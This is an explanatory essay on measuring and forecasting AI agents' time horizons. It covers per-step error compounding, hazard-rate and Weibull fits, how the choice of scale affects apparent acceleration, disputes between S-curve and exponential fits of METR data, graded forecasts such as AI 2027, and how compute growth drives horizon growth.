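Another explanation starts from the fact that long tasks have many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and if errors are independent and never repaired, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to calculate a horizon in steps. For a 50% chance of success, it is

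n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Success per step | Errors per 1,000 steps | 50% horizon, in steps | 80% horizon, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 10 | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 5 | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising accuracy p from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point but makes the horizon ten times longer. When p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon.

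The same progress can then look like a slowdown on a test of single steps. If the horizon doubles six times, from 1 step to 64, accuracy per step rises from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96%, 98% and 99%. The gains shrink from 21 points to about one, so someone plotting accuracy would see the curve flatten even though the horizon was growing exponentially.

*Log-linear Scaling is Worth the Cost due to Gains in Long-Horizon Tasks* argues that most of the economic value is in long tasks, where small gains in accuracy compound. It is responding to the argument that more training compute must eventually stop being worthwhile, because each extra point of accuracy requires multiplying the compute. In a correction, a commenter pointed out that the chance of success on k steps, pᵏ, is not exponential in the per-step success rate p. The longest feasible task does, however, grow faster than linearly as p rises.

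A horizon that grows faster than linearly doesn't necessarily grow exponentially. If p rose by one percentage point per year from 90%, the horizon would become infinite after ten years, when p reached 100%. Exponential growth requires the error rate to fall by the same factor each year. Compounding turns that steady reduction into exponential growth, but it doesn't explain why the error rate would fall so steadily.

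Sinha and colleagues tested the step-by-step picture with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number. Each turn, they named one or more words, and the model had to look up the numbers and keep a running total. With one word per turn, five of the seven models were almost perfect on the first step. But the best one, which had to answer without reasoning first, had less than a 50% chance of an error-free run by turn 15. Larger models kept an accurate total for much longer than small ones, even when the small ones were about as good at a single step.

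Models that reason before answering did far better. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete four steps, but R1, the reasoning version, completed more than 100.

The experiment also contradicts the formula's assumption of a constant error rate, because models without reasoning became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the models' earlier turns. Models did somewhat worse at turn 100 than at the start even when the record contained no errors, and they did worse still when it contained more. Their earlier mistakes made later ones more likely. This was also true of larger models, but not of reasoning models.

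### Do AI agents have a half-life?

METR's tasks don't divide neatly into steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used minutes of human work instead. His starting point is the *hazard rate*, the chance of failing in the next minute of work for an agent that hasn't failed yet. If the hazard rate is constant, the chance of finishing a task of length t is

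p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

and the 50% horizon h is a half-life, like that of a radioactive element. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Under this model, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon should be about one seventieth of it. A system with a 12-hour 50% horizon would be 99% reliable on tasks of about ten minutes.

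Ord found that this curve fitted METR's original data roughly as well as METR's own curve, even though it has one adjustable number and METR's has two. It also explains why 50% and 80% horizons double at the same pace. But Kwa and colleagues had already found a fourfold to sixfold gap between 50% and 80% horizons, which is larger than the threefold gap that a constant hazard rate predicts. The model fits human results worse. Humans succeeded on about half of the tasks at the 1.5-hour mark, so a constant hazard rate predicts about 6% at 12 hours, but the actual figure was still above 20%.

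In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

p(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k)

The parameter s stretches or compresses the whole curve. A k of 1 means a constant hazard rate, and a lower k means the rate falls as the task goes on. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that k was clearly below 1 for every AI model, typically around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. A system with a 12-hour 50% horizon has a 99% horizon of ten minutes with a k of 1, but less than 40 seconds with a k of 0.6. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives 99% horizons about 20 times longer. Ord concludes that nobody really knows the 99% horizons.

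The title of that post overstates the evidence, for a reason Ord himself had raised in a 2025 footnote. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour for some agent and the other half have a half-life of ten hours. The agent fails 28% of one-hour tasks. Lengthening the tasks from ten hours to eleven, however, reduces its successes by only 7%, because nearly all its successes at that length are on the easier kind of task. The overall hazard rate therefore seems to fall, although it is constant within each task.

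*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that this is a general problem. Whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates can reproduce METR's curve exactly, and so can a mixture of tasks with rising hazard rates. In a simulation with a constant hazard rate and varied tasks, a Weibull fit gave k = 0.53, which looks just like the AI results.

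Repeated attempts at the same task help separate the explanations because they show how much tasks of the same length differ. Zhao reanalyzed METR's repeated runs and found no sign that the hazard rate falls during a task. In METR's original data, the estimates suggested a rising hazard rate for all five leading models. The newer data are less clear. The most careful comparison was possible for five leading models and suggested a rising rate for three of them, while an analysis restricted to tasks with measured human times found a rising rate for none of ten models.

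Even these results depend on the opening steps of a long task being no harder than the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic. The reasoning model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. The drop was larger for gpt-oss-20b, which was tested on tasks twice as long. The longer lists of numbers in the instructions accounted for most of the drop for Qwen3-8B and about half for gpt-oss-20b.

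So a constant half-life is a useful rule of thumb but not an exact fit, at least on these artificial tasks. Even so, horizons can still grow exponentially while single-step accuracy slowly approaches 100%. In Hamilton's fits, k changed little as models improved, and most of the progress was in s. Increasing s lengthens the horizon at every success rate by the same factor.

### Some tenfold jumps are easier than others

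If log horizons were an interval scale of difficulty, every doubling of the horizon would be an equal step in difficulty. METR's method assumes that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian checked this in October 2026 with 228 tasks and 26 AIs, replacing the straight line with a *spline*, a flexible curve that could take any shape that fit the data as long as it never went down.

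The spline is close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A half-hour task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult for an AI than a two-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold jumps and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the new curve on groups of tasks they had left out when fitting it. It beat the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures, mostly because it made better predictions for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. It gave some of those AIs horizons outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest AIs, the methods nearly agree, so the flat stretch has little bearing on the leading models of 2026.

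The nearly straight relationship holds for the tasks METR happened to build, which run up to 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why it should continue for longer ones. If difficulty levels off again beyond 30 hours, a small improvement in AI could take horizons from a week to several months. If difficulty rises more steeply, horizons could stall while AI keeps improving at the same rate.

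### Taking the hours literally

Claude Opus 4.6 has a 12-hour horizon, 7 hours longer than that of Opus 4.5, which came out less than three months earlier. If hours measured capability directly, that gain would be larger than all the progress from the beginning of AI research to Opus 4.5, which reached 5 hours. Very few people who used both models would say the difference was that large.

Noise in the 12-hour estimate accounts for some of this, and on the 80% horizon the step was only about 40% as large as everything before it. But hours still don't work as a measure of a model's general capability. Any exponential eventually produces the same absurdity, because each doubling adds as much as all previous growth combined. Multiplying by a constant to adjust for messy tasks doesn't help, since it shrinks every step by the same proportion.

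A good reply is that employers don't buy capability in general. Sinha and colleagues point out that people are often paid for their time, so the length of the tasks a system can complete may be a better guide to its economic value than its accuracy on short questions. METR (2026), in a January note on the limits of the measure, similarly describes the horizon as an amount of serial human labor. If a contractor charges $100 an hour, a 12-hour assignment costs $1,200 and a 5-hour one costs $500. The bill rises in proportion to the hours, which is a reason to plot the horizon on a linear scale rather than a logarithmic one.

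This justifies using hours to measure the value of a single completed assignment. But exponential growth in the horizon need not produce exponential growth in economic value, which also depends on how much paid work comes in assignments of each length. If there is as much work in tasks of 5 to 10 hours as in tasks of 10 to 20, and so on for each doubling, then every doubling of the horizon adds the same amount of work that AI can do, and exponential growth in the horizon gives linear growth in that work. If most of the value is in projects that last months, the horizon could double several times with little economic effect before further doublings had a very large one.

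### Did progress really speed up in 2024?

Whether progress sped up depends on the scale, because the scale determines the size of each step. Ho and colleagues found that growth on their scale rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units per year around April 2024. This 1.95-fold acceleration is much like the change in METR's horizons, so two measures built from different tests seem to confirm each other.

The statistical evidence for acceleration is weaker than it looks. Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, and it falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time. The 1.95-fold change was also just short of the twofold threshold they had set.

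Both measures may also bend because of the tests. METR's suite combines very short tasks (SWAA) with much longer ones from HCAST. Longer tasks separate models more sharply because many steps all have to go right. If accuracy per step improves from 90% to 95%, the success rate on a one-step task rises by 5 points, but on a ten-step task it rises from 35% to 60%. A model improving at a steady rate would therefore gain points faster once it had mastered the short tasks and moved on to the long ones. The share of METR's tasks that models solve does start rising faster at about 25%, which is roughly where the short tasks end.

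The ECI may have a similar distortion where newer benchmarks join older ones. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onward, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and their slopes are on average about one and a half times those of older benchmarks. Reasoning models, which are especially good at these tasks, also arrived in 2024. If the ECI is distorted this way, both measures share the problem, and their agreement is much weaker evidence. WeirdML has a gentle slope and shows no acceleration of its own, which fits this explanation.

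For METR's horizons, though, the explanation has two weaknesses. A sharper test changes how quickly success falls around the horizon, but not the point where success is 50%. It can shift the estimate only indirectly, through the single slope METR fits to both kinds of task. The timing also doesn't fit. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, about a year before the apparent speed-up, and its horizon of about four minutes was already well beyond the 30-second limit of the SWAA tasks.

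The artefact could plausibly explain part of the acceleration, but nobody has shown that it explains all of it. The starting point of the post-2024 trend is also uncertain because many models of the GPT-4 era had horizons in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found difficulty to be nearly flat. A good test for the artefact would be to recalculate the ECI, scoring each model only on benchmarks that predate it. If the bend disappeared, the new benchmarks would be the likely cause.

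### What no change of scale can alter

Replacing hours with their logarithm, or with any other quantity that rises whenever hours rise, doesn't change the order of the models or the dates at which they cross a fixed threshold. If Opus 4.6 is ahead of Opus 4.5 in hours, it is also ahead in log hours, though different tests can still produce different orders, as the coding and geography results show. The first model to reach a 50% horizon of eight hours does so on the same day whether the axis is in hours, doublings or points.

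Thresholds are a better subject for a forecast than rates of growth, because whether AI progress is exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. A forecast such as "AI will complete month-long software tasks half the time by June 2027" can be checked on any scale.

Forecasting the date still requires assuming a curve. The June 2027 date for month-long tasks assumes that horizons keep doubling every 131 days after Opus 4.6. A straight line in hours, drawn from the same model at the same starting speed, would give a date in late 2032.

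## Fitting different curves to the same data

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues published an S-curve fitted to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Its inflection point is June 6, 2025, which would mean that growth had been slowing for eight months by then. Kwa and colleagues had also tried an S-curve. According to Ge and colleagues, Kwa's team put the inflection point far in the future and used that to rule out a plateau any time soon. The two teams reached opposite conclusions from much of the same data, apparently mostly because they measured errors differently.

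### Errors in minutes and errors in doublings

Ge and colleagues compared curves by averaging the squared differences between each model's measured horizon and the fitted one. They don't state the unit, but the horizons must be in minutes. If they were in hours, a typical error would be five hours, which makes no sense because the longest horizon in the data was 2 hours 42 minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error (square root) |
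|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two S-curves multiplied | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two splines multiplied | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two exponentials multiplied | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single S-curve has by far the lowest error in the table, but it is the only curve fitted to minimize that error. METR's line was fitted to minimize errors in the logarithm of the horizon, and the three multiplied curves were fitted to maximize the probability of the observed passes and failures. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair.

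The bottom row shows how unfair the comparison is. Two multiplied exponentials can match METR's single one almost perfectly if the second contributes almost nothing, so the more flexible curve could not do much worse if both were fitted by the same criterion. Its error is eight times as large, which means the table at least partly ranks fitting methods rather than curve shapes.

Squared errors in minutes also give nearly all the weight to the newest models. If a curve gives 4 seconds for GPT-2 instead of 2, the error adds about 0.001 to the sum of squares. If it gives 81 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max instead of 162, the error adds 6,561, about six million times as much, although both values are off by a factor of two. When the errors are measured in logarithms, the two count equally.

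The approximate reconstruction of the S-curve below has its inflection point on June 6, 2025 and a ceiling of 200 minutes, and it reaches 162 minutes in November 2025.

| Model | Measured horizon | S-curve | Error in minutes | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | 2 seconds | 0.00002 seconds | 0.03 | 16.5 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | about 5 minutes | 10 seconds | 5 | 5 |
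| o3 (April 2025) | 92 minutes | 78 minutes | 14 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 137 minutes | 126 minutes | 11 | 0.1 |

To bend in mid-2025, the curve has to double about every 80 days before then, which makes its estimate of GPT-2's time horizon about 90,000 times too short. Measured in minutes, though, this is the smallest error in the table. By contrast, METR's straight-line fit to the logarithms of the horizons accounts for 98% of the variation in those logarithms over the whole period.

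For data like these, fitting the logarithm of the horizon is better than fitting the horizon in minutes, because the uncertainty in a horizon is roughly proportional to its length. METR describes the uncertainty as often a factor of two in both directions, which is a second or two for GPT-2 and many hours for a 2026 model. Squared errors in minutes therefore give the most weight to the measurements with the largest errors. Fitting in minutes still has some merit, since a forecaster who cares about hours of work has no reason to care about GPT-2's two-second horizon, and an old trend may be a poor guide to a new technology.

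### What happened to the ceiling

Ge and colleagues don't report a ceiling, but it is twice the horizon at the inflection point, June 6, 2025. That date falls between the releases of o3 and Grok 4, whose METR horizons in August 2025 were 1 hour 32 minutes and 1 hour 50 minutes, as listed by tdo. Doubling both gives a ceiling of roughly 3 to 3.7 hours.

METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its results on December 19, 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, whose data stop one model earlier. The first estimate of Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, but its interval reached down to 1 hour 49 minutes, so it was too imprecise to refute the ceiling. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, but METR measured it on the enlarged suite, which lengthened GPT-5's horizon by 55%. If the ceiling rises by the same proportion, it becomes 4.7 to 5.7 hours, which overlaps with the Opus 4.6 interval because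 that interval starts at 5.3 hours. Later models, above all Claude Mythos 5, clearly exceeded the ceiling.

Astral Codex Ten ranks the paper first in a mock hall of fame for misidentified S-curves, ahead of a long series of forecasts that solar installations were about to level off. This is a bit harsh on a paper that called continued exponential growth "plausible", but the version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, makes it harder to defend. Its title is *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, whereas the preprint's title was a question. The abstract repeats the preprint's claims, including that the inflection point has already passed, and adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

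METR's general objection to S-curves would apply even if this one had done better, because with only early data to fit, small differences can "yield wildly different asymptotes". The failure of a curve that levels off at four hours is therefore no evidence against a ceiling of 400 hours.

### Stacked S-curves

The more interesting part of the paper turns its account of one technology taking over from another into a formula, in which base ability and reasoning ability multiply each other:

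h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Here d is the release date, b and r are S-curves for base and reasoning ability, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. For models that don't reason, r is zero. Ge and colleagues fitted this equation to the passes and failures on individual tasks, which avoids the problem with minutes. Their estimated inflection points are November 21, 2024, for base ability and June 6, 2026, for reasoning.

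On this account, reasoning ability was still speeding up when the paper came out, which is why the model agreed with METR's exponential until about July 2026. But at most seven of the 15 AI models are reasoning models, and the fitted inflection point is more than six months after the last one was released. METR's objection applies in full, because the date of the bend is estimated only from data that precede it.

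Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about stacks of S-curves. Take k of them, all equally steep, with inflection points spaced α apart (α must be at least 2), and multiply them together:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Before the first inflection point, f grows like e^(kx), an ordinary exponential. After the last one, it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself. In between, it is approximately

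f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2) · (k − x/α)²)

They describe this middle phase as continued exponential growth with a shrinking base. The slope of log f here is k − x/α, which falls steadily from k to zero. With four S-curves, growth has slowed to about half its original rate by the time two have passed their inflection points. On METR's logarithmic chart, such a stack would bend downward for years before growth stopped, as doubling times lengthened, but METR's doubling times have become shorter.

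The theorem doesn't explain the data because every factor in it contributes growth from the beginning, as if training models to reason had already been helping GPT-2. The "1 +" in the fitted model prevents this, since a technology that doesn't exist yet multiplies the horizon by one. If a new technology arrives every two years and each eventually multiplies the horizon by 16, the horizon doubles four times every two years, or once every six months. On METR's chart, this would look like a slightly wavy straight line, which would go flat soon after new technologies stopped arriving. So a stack of S-curves can look like an exponential, even though this theorem doesn't establish it.

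Astral Codex Ten gives the airspeed record as another example of such a stack. Propellers gave way to turbojets and then to faster engines, each improving until it reached its limits. The record stopped at about 3,500 km/h, when nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor. Both sides of this dispute accept that individual technologies level off, but they disagree about whether AI's next technology will arrive in time to sustain growth.

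For people with no theory of what comes next, Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law, which is to expect a trend to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. If a trend is T years old, the chance that it lasts another t years is T/(T + t). Counting from 2019, AI's trend was about seven years old in 2026, so the chance of it ending within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%.

The estimate from Lindy's law depends heavily on when the trend is taken to have started. If the current trend began with reasoning models in late 2024, it was about two years old in late 2026, and it has a 50% chance of ending within another two years. Lindy's law can't be used to choose between the two starting dates, and Ge and colleagues' argument is mostly about that choice.

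### Four curves that fit equally well

A better test fits each shape in the same way and then compares them. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* does this for the enlarged suite. It estimates task difficulty and model ability together, with ability following one of four shapes over time. A straight line corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, a quadratic gives faster-than-exponential growth, a power law can bend either way, and a saturating curve has a ceiling. All four predict results left out of the fit about equally well, but their forecasts differ by years.

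| Path of ability | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

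The intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exact. It also leaves out older models. A METR researcher replied in the comments that including models back to GPT-2 should favor the straight line or a power law that bends slightly upward. Adding them produced a kink that no single smooth trend fits well, and did not show which curve fits best.

The power law could bend upward or downward, and it bent upward when fitted to the data. This is some evidence against a gradual slowdown, but not against an abrupt one, and the saturating curve fit the data as well as the others. A fifth curve, on which the horizon becomes infinite on a specific date, failed completely because the estimated date barely differed from the one assumed at the start.

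Asking for more reliable work changes the dates as much as changing the curve does. If AI has to succeed on 80% of randomly chosen month-long tasks, the straight line gives October 2030 instead of September 2028. (A statistician who works with METR objected that a similar model gave much longer 80% horizons, so this shift could be too large.)

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests curves in a way that is closer to real forecasting. It fits eight curves to the data up to some date, measures how well they predict the results of models released in the following months, then moves the date forward and repeats. It found that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of its four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, and an index of mathematics tests. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted those three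 measures best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

This result supports part of Ge and colleagues' account, since reasoning does look like a separate technology with its own trend. It doesn't test the rest, because none of Epoch AI's eight curves has a ceiling, so a plateau could not have come out best. Several curves that keep getting steeper also predicted well, and Epoch AI concludes that it can't determine a growth rate.

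### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

The best-known forecasts of this kind come from the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. The case for shrinking doubling times rests on the prospect of AI speeding up AI research and on the nature of long tasks.

A person who can do a three-month project can usually do a three-year one with much the same skills. If the same is true of AI, doublings should get easier once it has those skills, and the horizon could go from months to years with little further progress. Ryan Greenblatt makes a version of this argument in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), but expects it to matter only beyond month-long tasks, and later for AI than for people. Greenblatt gave a 10% to 15% chance that, before that point, doubling times would average half the expected 170 days. Daniel Kokotajlo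 of the AI Futures Project put the chance at about 35%.

Cotra gives a different reason, which is that long projects are easier to divide than short tasks. Nobody can split the debugging of one failing test among several people, but most year-long software projects are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each. An AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore manage projects of almost any size, with some copies dividing up the work and others doing it. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since dividing up a six-month project well might take two months.

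A third argument compares AI with people instead of with a fixed success rate. People fail more often on longer tasks too. Suppose the log-odds of success fall in a straight line with the logarithm of task length, for both people and AI:

people: a − β·log t  AI: A − B·log t

If AI is better at short tasks but declines faster as tasks get longer, A is larger than a and B is larger than β. AI is then more reliable up to the task length t at which the two lines cross, where log t = (A − a)/(B − β). As B approaches β, the denominator approaches zero and the crossing point goes to infinity. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* extrapolates from this, and the figure in its title is about 845,000 years.

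This is a good argument that a horizon relative to people could become infinite in finite time. But we can't use it to predict when that would happen, because the prediction requires a reliable trend in the slopes, and the slopes are mostly noise. When METR compared ways of fitting its success curves, giving every model the same slope produced the best predictions for tasks left out of the fit.

### Why the last few models matter so much

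The simplest faster-than-exponential fit adds one term to METR's straight line:

log₂ h = a + b·t + c·t²

If c is positive, doubling times shrink. Most of the evidence about c comes from the earliest and latest data points, and its effect on a forecast grows with the square of time.

If seven models are released six months apart and the last one's measured horizon is twice its true value, a straight-line forecast for three years after the last model rises by 1.1 doublings, a factor of 2.2. A quadratic forecast rises by 5.7 doublings, a factor of about 50. An error of this size is ordinary for METR's measurements. The newest models also have the least certain horizons. Most of the progress in 2025 fell between one and four hours, a range where the suite had only 14 tasks, according to a comment on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*.

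In April 2026, for example, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cut the project's estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. It cited METR's enlarged task suite, a closer look at the existing data, and three new models: Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an "automated coder" would require from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. An automated coder is AI that a leading company would give up all its human software engineers to keep. His median date for that milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

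By August, the group had become unhappy with horizons as a basis for forecasts. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it's unclear which horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. They add that people disagree strongly about to what extent horizons grow faster than exponentially as effective compute rises, which can produce vastly different forecasts. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

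Their November update depends even more on a single new piece of evidence. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI sped up progress 1.7-fold. Under even their most aggressive model in August, the chance of that much acceleration by November was less than 4%. When they kept only the model runs that matched this speed-up, the median date for an AI that can replace a company's whole research staff became February 2027.

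Several of the simpler methods, which assume no further speed-up from automation, gave dates between late 2027 and mid-2028. The forecast of very rapid progress therefore doesn't depend entirely on faster-than-exponential growth, although the choice of curve still changes the date by up to a year and a half.

### How the forecasts have done

*AI 2027* came with a faster-than-exponential curve for 80% time horizons, which tdo reads as reaching four hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes that August, and Claude Opus 4.5's was 27 minutes in November. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted across all the scenario's quantitative predictions. They raised this estimate to 75% as more data came in.

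In early 2025, Greenblatt had also taken seriously the possibility of very fast progress, such as a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, the best model that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Greenblatt then predicted doublings every 170 days for about the next two years, and halved the probability of very short timelines. That forecast soon looked too slow. Starting from GPT-5's horizon on the enlarged suite, it gives 7.4 hours for early February 2026, when Opus 4.6 was released with a horizon of 12 hours.

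In January, Cotra's median forecast for the horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. A steady exponential from five hours to that median passes 6.6 hours in early February and reaches 12 in July, so Opus 4.6 was about five months ahead of that curve. In March, Cotra guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if it was still measurable.

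| Forecast | Implied horizon | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, faster than exponential | 4 hours at 80%, end of 2025 | 27 minutes (Opus 4.5) |
| Greenblatt's fast case, early 2025 | 8 hours at 50%, August 2025 | 2.3 hours (GPT-5) |
| Ge and colleagues, single S-curve | never above about 4 hours (6 on the newer suite) | 12 hours (Opus 4.6) |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 7.4 hours at 50%, February 2026 | 12 hours (Opus 4.6) |
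| Cotra, January 2026 | 6.6 hours at 50%, February 2026 | 12 hours (Opus 4.6) |

The forecasts for 2025 were too high, and those for 2026 were too low. The last two misses aren't independent, since both depend on the estimate for Opus 4.6, whose very wide interval includes both forecasts. They look like real misses because METR's November update, according to Newsroom America, showed some capabilities still improving exponentially. The update also counts against the two-part model of Ge and colleagues, which had diverged from METR's exponential in July and moved toward a plateau. There is no comparable record of forecasts to check for work that requires judgment.

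### Seven invented models

A small invented dataset shows why the argument has been hard to settle. It has seven models released six months apart, with their horizons in the second column. The exponential doubles every 6.2 months. The S-curve has a ceiling of 12 hours and an inflection point seven months after the last model's release.

| Month | Invented horizon | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
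| 0 | 4 min | 4.2 min | 4.0 min |
| 6 | 9 min | 8.3 min | 8.2 min |
| 12 | 15 min | 16 min | 17 min |
| 18 | 34 min | 32 min | 33 min |
| 24 | 60 min | 62 min | 66 min |
| 30 | 130 min | 121 min | 123 min |
| 36 | 220 min | 236 min | 215 min |
| 42 | – | 7.7 h | 5.6 h |
| 48 | – | 15 h | 7.7 h |
| 60 | – | 57 h | 10.6 h |
| 72 | – | 218 h | 11.6 h |

When error is measured in doublings, the two curves fit equally well, each with a typical error of about 7%. When it is measured in minutes, the S-curve seems to fit much better, with a mean squared error of 15 against 49, but over 90% of that difference comes from the last model.

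If the last model's horizon were 250 minutes instead of 220, a difference much smaller than METR's usual uncertainty, the exponential would fit better than any S-curve with a finite ceiling when errors are measured in doublings. The best estimate of the ceiling would then move from some number of hours to infinity.

Measurements of new models would eventually show which forecast is right, but the next model would come too soon. Six months after the last model, the two forecasts differ by a factor of 1.4, well within the error of a single measurement. After a year they differ by a factor of two. One ordinary measurement could distinguish them only after two years, when the forecast horizons are 57 hours and 10.6 hours, and it would need tasks long enough to measure a 57-hour horizon.

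## Why each gain costs more, and what has kept progress going

Several curves fit the same horizons, so forecasters also look at which inputs have driven the trend and whether developers can keep supplying them. The largest input is training compute, which has been doubling about every six months. Arguments for a slowdown mostly rest on what happens when that growth falters, while arguments for a speed-up mostly rest on AI doing some of the research itself.

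### Where the logarithm comes from

Under logarithmic returns, capability ≈ a + b · log(resources), where a and b are constants. Raising spending from $1 million to $10 million therefore adds as much capability as raising it from $1 billion to $10 billion, although the second increase costs a thousand times as much.

The idea grew out of *scaling laws*, formulas that relate a model's prediction errors to its size, training data and compute. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that language models became better at predicting the next piece of text in a very regular way:

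error ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Each tenfold increase in compute cuts this error by 11%, so three in a row remove 11%, 10% and 9% of the original error. These steps are nearly equal because a power with a small exponent k behaves much like a logarithm. R^(−k) equals e^(−k·ln R), which is close to 1 − k·ln R when k·ln R is small.

But predicting text is different from doing useful work, and the scaling laws don't show which horizon corresponds to a given prediction error. Altman's statement in *Three Observations* is a looser rule of thumb that also includes the compute a model uses while answering, which the early scaling laws left out.

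Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, drew a business lesson from the formula on a podcast in 2025. *Intelligence = log(Compute)*, a blog essay by "just a tourist", reports his lesson as being that whoever can do lots of compute is a big winner. The logarithm alone doesn't imply this, since a company with ten times its rival's compute is only one step ahead in capability. His conclusion also requires value to rise steeply with capability. If value grows exponentially with capability, the exponential can cancel the logarithm, so that doubling the compute doubles the value. But the essay calls this a toy equation, and the two cancel exactly only if the constants happen to match.

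If compute grows by the same factor g each year, capability rises by b · log g a year. The horizon can then grow exponentially, because small gains in reliability compound over a long task. If compute starts doubling every year instead of quadrupling, log g falls by half, so capability rises half as much each year. The horizon still grows exponentially, but it takes twice as long to double.

### What a compute slowdown would do

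Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned this reasoning into a model. It starts with the horizon, h, which depends on training compute C and on a multiplier A for better algorithms:

h = F(A · C)

If A doubles, developers get as much out of their chips as they would have from twice the compute. The product A · C is the "effective compute". The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

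dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. For that rate to stay constant, E^λ and A^β must grow equally fast, so A grows λ/β times as fast as E.

The model then uses two facts about 2019 to 2025, which are that horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. Both can be true in this model only if F is a power law, h ∝ (A · C)^γ. If training compute and experimental compute grow at the same rate g, then

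growth rate of h = γ · (1 + λ/β) · g

Everything on the right except g, the growth rate of compute, is constant, so halving g halves the growth rate of the horizon. Slower compute growth slows the horizon's growth both because training runs grow more slowly (the 1 in the parentheses) and because researchers can run fewer experiments than they otherwise would have (the λ/β).

To check the power law, Whitfill and colleagues used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in each family differ in size but share nearly the same algorithms, so A is fixed. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute over about four orders of magnitude, and the estimated γ was 0.454. At that value, doubling the horizon through training compute alone takes 4.6 times as much compute.

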